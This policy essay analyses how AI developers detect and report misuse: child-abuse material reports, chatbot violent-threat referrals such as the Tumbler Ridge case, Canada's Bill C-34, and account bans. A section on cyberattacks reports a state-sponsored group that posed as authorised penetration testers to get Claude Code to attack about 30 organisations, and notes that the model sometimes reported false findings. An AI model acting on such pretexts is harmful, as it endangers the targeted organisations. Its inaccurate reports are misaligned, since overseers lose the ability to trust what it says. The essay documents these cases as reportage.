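These counts do not show whose models attract the most abuse, partly because a company that searches more thoroughly will report more. OpenAI may also file several reports about one user, and it counts follow-up reports separately. After NCMEC complained about missing details, xAI resubmitted its reports with more information. The resubmitted reports concerned 28,255 users. If those were all the users behind its 2025 reports, xAI filed nearly five reports per user.

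NCMEC received 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the 2025 reports as follows:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's screening of training data | about 1.1 million |
| Users who used AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | over 133,000 |
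| Users who uploaded a file and asked a model to make abuse material | over 30,000 |
| Other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chats about exploitation | over 3,000 |

The police could act on none of Amazon's reports. About 182,000 of the roughly 400,000 other reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. NCMEC's figures do not show how many of those gave the police a usable lead. More than 90% of xAI's reports were unusable when it first filed them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), and none of the 2,838 from the image-generation company Invoke AI contained a usable location. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked NCMEC how many AI-linked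 reports it had made available to American police and which companies had sent them.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon collected images and videos from the public web to train its models and checked them against a database of known abuse material. It removed and reported any matches. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), a republished Bloomberg investigation, quotes a company spokesperson as saying Amazon had deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold." Some hashing methods give similar codes to similar pictures, and whoever runs the check decides how similar two codes must be to count as a match. A loose setting catches altered copies of abuse images but also flags many innocent pictures.

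People at Amazon later reviewed the 1,098,047 files it had reported and concluded that 99.6% were false positives. Only 4,376 were abuse material, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

Software that is rarely wrong about any single file can still produce figures like these. Amazon scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one innocent item in 1,800. It found 4,376 real cases, or at most about one in 457,000 items. Innocent files were so much more common that even a tiny error rate produced 250 false alarms for each real case.

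The loose setting made sense for cleaning training data, because removing an innocent photograph from a collection of billions does almost no harm, while keeping an abuse image could teach a model to produce more of them. But Amazon also used that setting to decide what to report, a mistake that added to the work of NCMEC and the police.

Even the 4,376 correct reports were useless at first, because they omitted the source of the images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) quotes NCMEC's complaint that Amazon's reports did not include even the file or its hash, so nobody outside the company could discover the errors. NCMEC learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

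The reports also misled the public. The form has a single checkbox for "Generative AI," which Amazon ticked because it was training AI models. In July 2025, The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year and described a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, and none concerned an AI-generated image. Pfefferkorn faults Amazon for the reports and NCMEC for a form with no way to distinguish a company cleaning its data from a user making abuse images. She concludes that few reports involved AI-made material. NCMEC's full-year figures are less reassuring because they include the 30,000 reports of users who tried to make such material from an uploaded file.

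Public criticism led companies to improve their reports, which the statute had not done. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Amazon, xAI and six other companies in April 2026. By August, Amazon was using human reviewers to check matches from the public web before reporting them, and was including the web address of each file, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). xAI had added names, email addresses and login locations to its reports, along with the prompts used to generate images. NCMEC told the committee that the police could now investigate offenders more effectively, but did not publish a new count of usable reports.

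### A father locked out of his accounts

A false report about a user can do much more harm than Amazon's false alarms, which did not identify any suspects and so did not lead police to investigate innocent people. In 2022 Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment. The father's phone automatically copied them to Google's servers, and Google's software flagged them as abuse material.

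Google closed the father's account and reported him. He lost his email, his family photographs and his phone number, which was also with Google. The San Francisco police obtained a warrant for the contents of the account, investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account. The police could clear him because they had the power to gather more facts, but they could not overturn Google's decision.

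One case cannot show how often this happens. NCMEC publishes the number of reports but not the number of people the police cleared, and a person who loses an account over such an accusation has good reason to keep quiet. The father's photographs were new images, which a hash list cannot identify, so a classifier had to judge them by their appearance. A medical photograph can look much like a criminal one.

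### Why other misuse is harder to identify

Most misuse of AI depends on what the user intends. An attacker and a network's owner can send identical requests to find weaknesses in the network. Child sexual abuse images, however, are normally illegal whatever the user wanted them for. Copyright infringement is harder to judge because of fair use.

The same images also circulate for years. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to NCMEC in 2025 were unique. Once analysts have confirmed a file and added it to a list, software can recognize later copies without judging what they show. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for fraud or cyberattacks, since an offender can word each request differently.

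Anthropic's figures show how much developers rely on this advantage. Hash matching produced 12,614 of its 15,079 reports, or 84%, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child, which somebody has to identify by interpreting words and circumstances. Those offenses may be rare on Anthropic's services or simply hard to detect. Either way, most of developers' experience in this field comes from matching known files, which is weak evidence of how well they would judge a conversation.

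### Searches by choice and searches by law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government but does not restrict private companies. If a developer scans uploads by choice and reports what it finds, prosecutors can generally use the evidence. If the government compels the scan or encourages it strongly enough, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The scan then becomes a warrantless government search, and courts generally exclude the evidence. A law ordering developers to search could therefore make some offenders harder to convict.

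Section 2258A has survived challenges on this ground because it does not require anyone to search. In United States v. Rosenow, a federal appeals court reasoned that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" and that companies are free not to search. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) considers whether a similar law could cover catastrophic misuse of AI, such as designing a deadly virus or attacking critical infrastructure.

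California's legislature passed a bill along these lines, SB 1047, which would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. De Mello Barreto sees a practical benefit in central reporting, because a user banned by one developer can move to another that currently may never hear of the ban.

A company that must report the abuse material it finds, but need not search for it, may choose to find less. Meta reports abuse images from public Facebook pages but cannot see what people send on WhatsApp, which encrypts messages by default. AI developers could similarly limit what they see by running models on users' own devices, or by using encryption that lets a model process text the developer cannot read.

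There is some evidence that companies aren't looking for this material. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but only about 300 filed anything in 2025, and five of those accounted for over three-quarters of the reports. Some of the companies that filed nothing probably had nothing to report. The leading AI developers have no legal duty to search, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all told Bloomberg that they scan their training data. Amazon's experience might make another company hesitate to scan, because scanning led to the million reports that Amazon had to explain to the Senate.

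### Records instead of reports

As an alternative, de Mello Barreto suggests requiring developers to keep certain records of how people use their models, as banks do. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's recordkeeping rules in California Bankers Association v. Shultz in 1974. Banks had to keep the records, but the government needed legal process to see them. The rules also covered particular kinds of transactions and were clearly connected to law enforcement. By analogy, a developer would keep records of specified high-risk activity, and the police would need a court's permission to read them.

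Conversations with a chatbot may deserve more protection than bank records. Courts long held that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they hand to a company. In Carpenter v. United States, in 2018, the Supreme Court departed from that rule for records of a cell phone's past locations. Courts now tend to consider how revealing the information is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether the person can avoid producing it. De Mello Barreto finds the first factor worrying because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and the second because so many people use chatbots. The third is a weaker reason for protection, since users choose to type each question, while phones send their location automatically. It would become stronger if people could no longer do their jobs without AI.

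De Mello Barreto concludes from this that the Constitution might allow a recordkeeping duty but that blanket monitoring would be suspect. The article outlines several safeguards. Software would scan only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, and developers could not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk. They would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could not use the data to pursue lesser crimes, an independent board would watch for expansion of the monitoring, and users could sue over improper access.

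These limits would spare most users, but the proposal has a legal weakness. A law that requires developers to scan for even a short list of dangers requires them to search, whereas the court in Rosenow relied on the fact that section 2258A does not. Shultz supports a duty to keep records and report certain transactions, but it offers much less support for a duty to read everyone's conversations to decide which ones to keep. The government would have to persuade a court that such a search is reasonable without a warrant, and it might succeed by pointing to the prospect of a catastrophe.

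Signs of catastrophic misuse would also be harder to define than a list of hashes. A biologist's questions about a virus can resemble a terrorist's, and there are far more biologists than terrorists. Because this crime is so rare, even software much more accurate than Amazon's could flag hundreds of researchers for every real threat.

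## Reporting violent threats made to chatbots

A message to a chatbot about shooting somebody may come from a novelist, an angry teenager or a person who owns a gun and means it. An AI developer usually has only the conversation to judge by. According to *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article republished by The Star, American technology companies generally may not reveal users' private conversations without a judge's permission. The exceptions include emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, when a developer may call the police but does not have to.

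On January 1, 2025, a soldier named Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing himself and injuring seven bystanders. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy them along his route. OpenAI found the messages only after the police had identified him and one of its investigators looked him up. The company then set up its current alert system, an internal channel where software notifies staff of users whose conversations are becoming more alarming.

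### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 this monitoring flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, Canada. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police.

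OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police. The company's rule called for a referral only if a user posed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it concluded that this user did not. It banned the account. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against both users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause a family.

On February 10, 2026, a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, six of them children, and injured at least 25. Van Rootselaar, then 18, died at the school, apparently by suicide, and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) named her as the suspect. OpenAI then contacted the RCMP. After her name became public, the company also found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. OpenAI disclosed this in O'Leary (2026), a letter from its vice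 president of global policy to Canada's AI minister.

The local police already knew Van Rootselaar. They had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and temporarily removed guns. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) adds that one call followed a fire she started while on drugs. She had also made a Roblox game that simulated a mass shooting at a mall. Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, notes that doctors had hospitalized her involuntarily more than once, and that the guns lawfully belonged to someone else, who had petitioned to get them back.

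The police knew about the mental-health crises and the guns, while OpenAI knew about the violent scenarios. A report from OpenAI might have led an officer to oppose the return of the guns, if that question was still open, or to press for a new psychiatric assessment. But the report would have arrived about eight months before the shooting, and OpenAI had found no imminent plan. Officers who had already visited several times might have made one more visit and closed the file.

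The ban seems to have achieved little, since Van Rootselaar apparently kept using ChatGPT under another account. A ban without a referral can even make matters worse if the user moves to a service that does not check for threats.

The staff in June 2025 could not know that the shooting would happen, though it makes their decision look plainly wrong now. Judging the decision fairly would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things that year and hurt nobody. Reporting every such user would clearly have been right if there were five of them, but if there were 50,000, it would have sent the police to the homes of a great many harmless people.

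### How OpenAI decides now

In the letter, dated February 26, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags violence. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later assured the minister that the company would re-examine past cases under its new rules, according to Diab. The company has also apologized.

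OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria some months before the letter. Under the newer rules, a user can qualify for referral without having discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it found the account today.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the whole process. Suppose a user spends a week telling ChatGPT that a former boss deserves to die, then asks when the office opens. The model should refuse to help plan an attack. Separately, monitoring software flags the account, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behavior. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.

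Investigators examine escalated cases more thoroughly and rate the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental-health and behavioral experts on difficult cases. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. It doesn't report most cases, including most of those in which it bans a user for violence. Banned users can appeal to the company.

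The test still contains the word "imminent," although the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened eight months after the account was flagged. If OpenAI would now refer that account, it must be reading the word loosely. That may be sensible, but outsiders can't predict from the published wording which conversations OpenAI will refer.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or break them down by type of threat. It also did not report the number of arrests or charges, a figure for any earlier quarter, or how many users or conversations it had screened.

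ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, according to The Star's article, so 200 referrals would be one for every four million users. OpenAI files roughly 63,000 child-safety reports in an average quarter, about 300 times as many. But the number of referrals is large compared with the number of government requests for user data. OpenAI received 794 of these requests in the first half of 2026, only 28 of them emergency requests. That is about 400 a quarter, or about two for every user the company now refers voluntarily.

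OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or any other specific measure.

### What happened to people after a referral

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news stories as evidence. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accuse of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI. According to Terra's *Brasileiro é preso após FBI identificar plano de matar o filho* (2026), the FBI alerted Brazil's Justice Ministry, and the state's civil police arrested him.

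The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies, according to Rijo, who relies on a news report citing the BBC.

The missing replies could matter a great deal because they might show whether the user made the threat unprompted or it emerged from a story the chatbot helped to write, and whether the chatbot encouraged him. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told The New York Times that the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that might reflect badly on its product. If the lawyer is right about what OpenAI sent, a developer that reports a user should have to hand over both sides of the conversation.

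The referral may have saved a child's life if the farmer meant what he wrote, but if he did not, it was a serious injustice, because he lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son over messages to a chatbot. His detention does not show whether he meant it.

A Florida case had a clearer result. The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* concerns a 25-year-old former financial analyst who told ChatGPT he would kill the woman by the end of the month. He had also recorded places she often went. The police arrested him after a report from OpenAI, and he received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring. (OpenAI's second news story was also about a cyberstalking case in Florida, quite possibly this one.)

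In Strasbourg, France, a 37-year-old man asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, probably after a referral from OpenAI, and an elite police unit arrested him on April 3, 2026. Officers found no weapon. Prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to Particle News' *FBI flag of ChatGPT threat leads to RAID arrest in Strasbourg*. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was involuntarily hospitalized after his release from custody.

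Neither arrests nor convictions measure how many attacks the referrals prevented. All three cases would count as successes if judged by arrests, but the Strasbourg case would count as a failure if judged by convictions, even though the man may have needed treatment and may have been dangerous without it. Three cases that reached the news also cannot represent the 200 or more that OpenAI referred in a single quarter.

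### Why most flags are false

People who plan attacks are so rare that even an excellent detector mostly flags harmless users. Let N be the number of users, n the number who are planning an attack, s the share of planners the detector catches, and f the share of everybody else it wrongly flags. Then

precision = (s × n) ÷ (s × n + f × (N − n))

All the figures in this example are assumed. A chatbot has a billion users, 100 of whom plan an attack over a year. Its detector catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.01% of the other users. It therefore flags 99 planners and about 100,000 harmless people, so about 0.1% of the people it flags are planning an attack.

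Catching the last planner would hardly change this result. For half of the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate a thousandfold, to about one user in ten million. If 0.01% were the error rate for each conversation instead of each user, and each user had 100 conversations a year, the detector would produce some 10 million false flags a year.

Precision improves when the crime is more common. The Brazilian and Florida cases concerned a son and a former girlfriend, and many more people plan to hurt someone close to them than plan a mass shooting. If 10,000 of the billion users were planning violence, the same detector would have a precision of about 9%.

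Human review can remove most of the false flags. Suppose reviewers spend 15 minutes on each flagged user and refer 80% of the planners and 1% of the harmless people to investigators. The investigators then spend ten hours on each referred case and keep 80% of the remaining planners and 10% of the remaining harmless people.

| Stage | Planners remaining | Harmless people remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
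| Automated detector | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| First human review | 79 | 1,000 | 7% |
| In-depth investigation | 63 | 100 | 39% |

The two stages take about 36,000 hours, the work of about 20 full-time employees. At $80 an hour, that costs about $2.9 million. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small one might not be able to. Employees also read the private conversations of about 100,000 harmless people, and the police receive the names of 100 of them. The two stages miss 37 of the 100 planners.

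The example probably overstates the accuracy of human review, because reviewers read the same words that misled the software. A convincing piece of crime fiction may well mislead both. Sean Zadig, the chief information security officer at Yahoo, said that judging a threat takes research into where the user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they have the means to carry it out. Reviewers who do that research can correct more of the software's mistakes, but they also intrude further on the people they investigate.

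### How strict the last stage should be

Low precision can still be acceptable when the harm is a massacre. In the example, the developer could refer all 1,079 people left after the first review, instead of the 163 left after the second. The police would then hear about 16 more planners and 900 more harmless people.

Suppose an attack does $50 million of harm, and investigating a harmless person costs $20,000 in police time and distress. The 900 extra mistakes would cost $18 million. The 16 extra planners would do $800 million of harm if nobody stopped them. Referring everyone is therefore worthwhile if referrals stop more than about 2% of planned attacks. If some of the harmless people spent weeks in jail and the average cost rose to $200,000, referrals would have to stop more than 22%.

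The right threshold for reporting depends heavily on how often a referral prevents violence, which nobody has measured. Tumbler Ridge is a discouraging example, because the police had already visited the home repeatedly and taken guns away. The Florida case is more encouraging, because officers could arrest a man who had named his victim and a deadline.

The calculation also assumes that the police can follow up on every referral. Mike German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told The New York Times that more reports might overwhelm law enforcement, which can do little with reports that are not timely, relevant and actionable. If every developer sent its unreviewed flags to the police, the result would resemble defensive reporting by banks.

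### Whether people will confide less in chatbots

Referrals may also change the behavior of people who are never reported. Diab argues that people increasingly use chatbots to explore difficult emotions in private. If they come to believe anything they say could lead to a police report, he expects those conversations to change or stop.

This is a prediction, and Diab offers no measurements to support it. It is plausible, and the losses could be large because so many people use chatbots. If fear of being reported cost each of the example's billion users ten cents a year, the total would be $100 million, more than five times the cost of the 900 extra mistakes. But most users never discuss violence and may never think about referrals.

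Some of the people most likely to hold back violent thoughts from a chatbot are people it could help. OpenAI says ChatGPT directs distressed users to crisis services and encourages them to contact professionals or people they trust. Somebody frightened by their own violent thoughts would miss this help if they kept quiet. People who intend violence may also learn from news reports of arrests to say less, or to use an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A detector that works well today could catch a smaller share of people planning violence later.

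A developer could study the effect by comparing how often people raised sensitive subjects before and after it announced a new referral policy. Total use of the chatbot would be a poor measure, since people could keep asking for recipes and code while avoiding those subjects.

Developers can reduce the fear by contacting somebody other than the police. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, and may notify them if it detects signs of acute distress. In April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. Many people would probably rather have the company call their sister than the police. But if a user is planning to kill a relative, calling the family could be useless or dangerous.

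### Proposals for who should decide

Marple wants lawmakers to require chatbot companies to file suspicious activity reports, as banks do. Marple thinks the police, not company employees, should determine which threats are credible. Marple also thinks chatbots give the police more information than search engines do, because a conversation contains much more than a cryptic search for "how to bomb." There would still be false positives, such as fiction, fantasy and realistic threats that researchers write to test a chatbot.

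Marple makes the good point that the police can check criminal records and gun ownership, which a developer usually can't. But bank reports mostly help investigators who already have a suspect, whereas a report of a violent threat has to prompt action by itself, often quickly. Zadig also fears that a duty to report would turn companies into government agents, the same legal objection that applies to compelled searches for abuse images.

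Diab opposes a reporting duty. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet providers to report child abuse material on their systems. But Diab argues that AI companies, unlike these groups, would have to predict behavior from "fragments of language." Even health professionals find this hard, even though they know a patient's history and may know whether the patient has access to weapons. Diab expects that a legal duty would lead companies to report ambiguous messages to protect themselves, leaving the police to sort them out.

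Diab is right about the incentive, but the lack of context is an equally good reason for a company to consult somebody who can tell whether a threat is real. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police had the context that OpenAI lacked, but they could not combine it with messages they had never seen. The main difficulty is the volume of reports, because the police cannot supply context for 100,000 people.

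Some commentators therefore propose an independent agency between the companies and the police. Its trained threat assessors would receive the companies' reports and pass on only the serious ones, much as Canada's financial intelligence agency does with reports from banks. A private company would no longer make the final decision about what reaches the police, and the police would not be overwhelmed by weak reports.

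Diab accepts both advantages but objects that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations, and that the agency would still have incomplete information. The first objection also applies to today's voluntary system, since OpenAI already scans conversations. The second depends on the agency's powers. An agency that could check reports against government records, as the Dutch financial intelligence unit did with bank reports, could judge them much better than OpenAI can, but it would also assemble sensitive files on many people who had done nothing wrong.

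For now, Diab prefers voluntary standards that governments work out with developers, the police and health professionals. That approach is quick and flexible, and it has already produced OpenAI's promises to Canada. But each developer can choose its own threshold and change it without telling anyone.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University would put most of the effort into preventing harm before police reporting is needed. Its memo to two Canadian ministers, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), calls police reporting a last resort that begins only when harm is already imminent. Owen and Hayes want developers to assess the risks of their chatbots, publish plans for reducing them and design their products to be safe for children. An independent regulator would enforce these duties.

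Owen and Hayes also want that regulator to see how developers flag content and when they call the police. OpenAI had defended its silence partly by saying that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if officers turned up unannounced. Owen and Hayes find the concern reasonable but don't think a company should settle it alone.

Design duties would help most where a chatbot makes violence easier or encourages it. They would help less with a user who has already decided to attack and only talks about it. Even if the chatbot rightly refuses to help, that user may still own a gun, and somebody must decide whether to report them. Design duties therefore cannot replace a referral policy.

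### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government adopted much of this approach in the Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, which it introduced on June 10, 2026. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots. The bill covers a chatbot if the public in Canada can use it and it can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, such as a friendship. That probably includes general assistants like ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

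The operator of a regulated chatbot would have several duties:

- It must take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will give users harmful content, such as material that incites violence.
- It must do the same for harmful behavior, including encouraging serious violence, posing as a doctor or lawyer, and using manipulation to make users emotionally attached.
- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure somebody, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with a human being available.
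- It must submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it.

The bill requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, but does not itself require operators to report threats to the police. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that somebody will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a much lower standard than OpenAI's, because the risk need not be imminent. The June 2025 account would quite possibly have met it.

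Operators could apparently ignore the guidelines without breaking the law, since the bill does not list them among an operator's duties. But the bill lets the government make regulations about users who express an intention to kill or injure. That power looks broad enough to allow a mandatory reporting rule later, without a new act of Parliament.

The bill expressly does not require operators to search proactively for harmful content, though regulations may require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material. In practice, a chatbot can't interrupt a user who expresses violent intentions unless software checks every conversation for them. The duty to interrupt doesn't require the company to keep or review what the software finds, so it intrudes less than a reporting duty. Still, a developer that has built this software could easily connect it to a reporting system.

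The duty to interrupt will also affect harmless users. A novelist writing in a character's voice, or a person venting about an ex-husband, may get a crisis line number. That does far less harm than a police visit, so a less precise detector is acceptable. However, under the bill, social media companies need not take measures against harmful content if those measures would unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression. The equivalent chatbot duties contain no such clause. Because the bill partly ties maximum penalties to a company's worldwide revenue, chatbot operators would have good reason to interrupt too often.

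The safety plans could include some of the information that OpenAI left out of its October figures. Each operator would have to tell the Commission its criteria for police referrals, how many it made, which agencies received them and in what circumstances. The published version would omit the circumstances. The bill does not require operators to report how many of the people they referred turned out to be harmless, which they could rarely know unless the police told them. The Commission could ask the RCMP for that number, which would be more useful than a count of referrals.

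Much of the bill's effect depends on later decisions. The government would set by regulation how many users a chatbot needs before the duties apply. It could also add smaller services that pose a significant risk and exempt systems that serve only specified purposes. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of an AI safety group, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness depends on how the details work out, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026).

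Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition member of Parliament who said the government estimates that the new regulator, the Commission, would need 12 to 18 months or more to appoint its members and start issuing rules or guidance. Until then, operators would have no official guidelines on when to call the police.

The bill may also face a constitutional challenge. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement that the justice minister must prepare for every government bill, lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. A guideline that companies may ignore raises fewer problems under the protection against unreasonable search than compulsory reporting would. This may be one reason the government chose the word "should," although companies could still feel strong pressure to comply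 with a regulator that can fine them for other things.

As of December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and planned to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. The debate has focused on a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and on the definition of online hate, and much less on when a chatbot company should call the police.

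## Blocking, banning and identity checks against cyberattackers

When a user hacks with a hosted model, part of the crime runs on the developer's own servers, whereas violence threatened in a chat would happen elsewhere. The developer can therefore stop part of the hacking by refusing a request or closing an account. But security professionals send many of the same requests as attackers, with the network owner's permission.

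### From a refused request to a banned account

Developers train their models to refuse plainly criminal requests, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. But a user who asks a model to find a way past the login page of a company's website may be a thief, or the company may have hired the user to try this, a service known as penetration testing. The model cannot check whether the company agreed.

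Classifiers screen requests and replies independently of the model's own judgment, and can cut off a reply before the user sees it. Anthropic's most capable models have real-time safeguards that block requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk, according to jc-aiwiki's *AI-enabled cyber threats MITRE ATT&CK*, an anonymous summary of the company's research.

Developers also look at whole accounts, because a series of requests can show misuse that a single request doesn't. One request to test a login page is weak evidence of an attack, but a user who tests the login pages of fifty unrelated companies in a week probably wasn't hired by all of them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists among the tools that find violations, along with reports from outsiders. As with violent threats, staff may review what the software flagged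 before the company warns the user, limits the account or closes it.

Anthropic's research gives another reason to look at the whole account. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The researchers summarized each user's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attackers' tactics and techniques. The full version, *Attack navigator*, concludes that orchestration, meaning how well users get the model and other tools to work together, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, rather than technical skill.

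A classifier that checks one request at a time will often miss an attack orchestrated across many requests, so account investigations are valuable. They are also slow, and the attack can continue in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), after a ban the company shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. It may also warn the victims.

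### A spying campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude models write and run software. The company concluded with high confidence that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and published an account of the campaign that November. The group had connected Claude Code to other software. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the result an autonomous attack platform in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

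The group pretended to be a security company carrying out authorized tests. It used the model to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

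Anthropic spent ten days tracing the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets and extracted private data.

The company did not name the victims or estimate their losses. It also didn't say when the first break-in happened, so outsiders can't tell how long the group worked unnoticed. Most of the 30 or so targets escaped, but some of them would probably have kept the attackers out anyway, and a state-sponsored group can return with another tool. The warnings may have helped more than the bans. Attackers still have the stolen passwords after their accounts are closed, but an organization that knows about the intrusion can change those passwords and search its network.

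A different kind of campaign gives a rough idea of how long detection can take. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models, which could help somebody build a copy. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July 2026, and it announced the disruption on September 30. OpenAI therefore took at most about three months from that earliest known activity to disrupt the campaign, and a hacker can do a great deal in much less time.

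Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the attacks as cheaper, not new. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable families of models. This could mean that the stronger safeguards on those models deter attackers, but the report would not include users who evaded the company's investigators.

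### Eleven million bans

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest, for January to June 2026. Its January 2026 edition, its 2025 edition and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) cover earlier periods.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
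| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These bans cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic does not say how many were for hacking. The 832 accounts in its study were a subset of its bans for cyber activity. Many of the non-hacking bans may have had nothing to do with harm, because Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban. The jump to 11.4 million could come from more misuse, more automated sign-ups or stricter software.

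The rise in successful appeals is more worrying. Bans grew nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but overturned bans grew about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether Anthropic's detection became less accurate as it banned more people or its reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

About 3.5% of banned users appealed in the first half of 2026. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably much lower, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But it is probably higher than the 42,000 bans that Anthropic overturned, because some innocent users give up or switch to a competitor.

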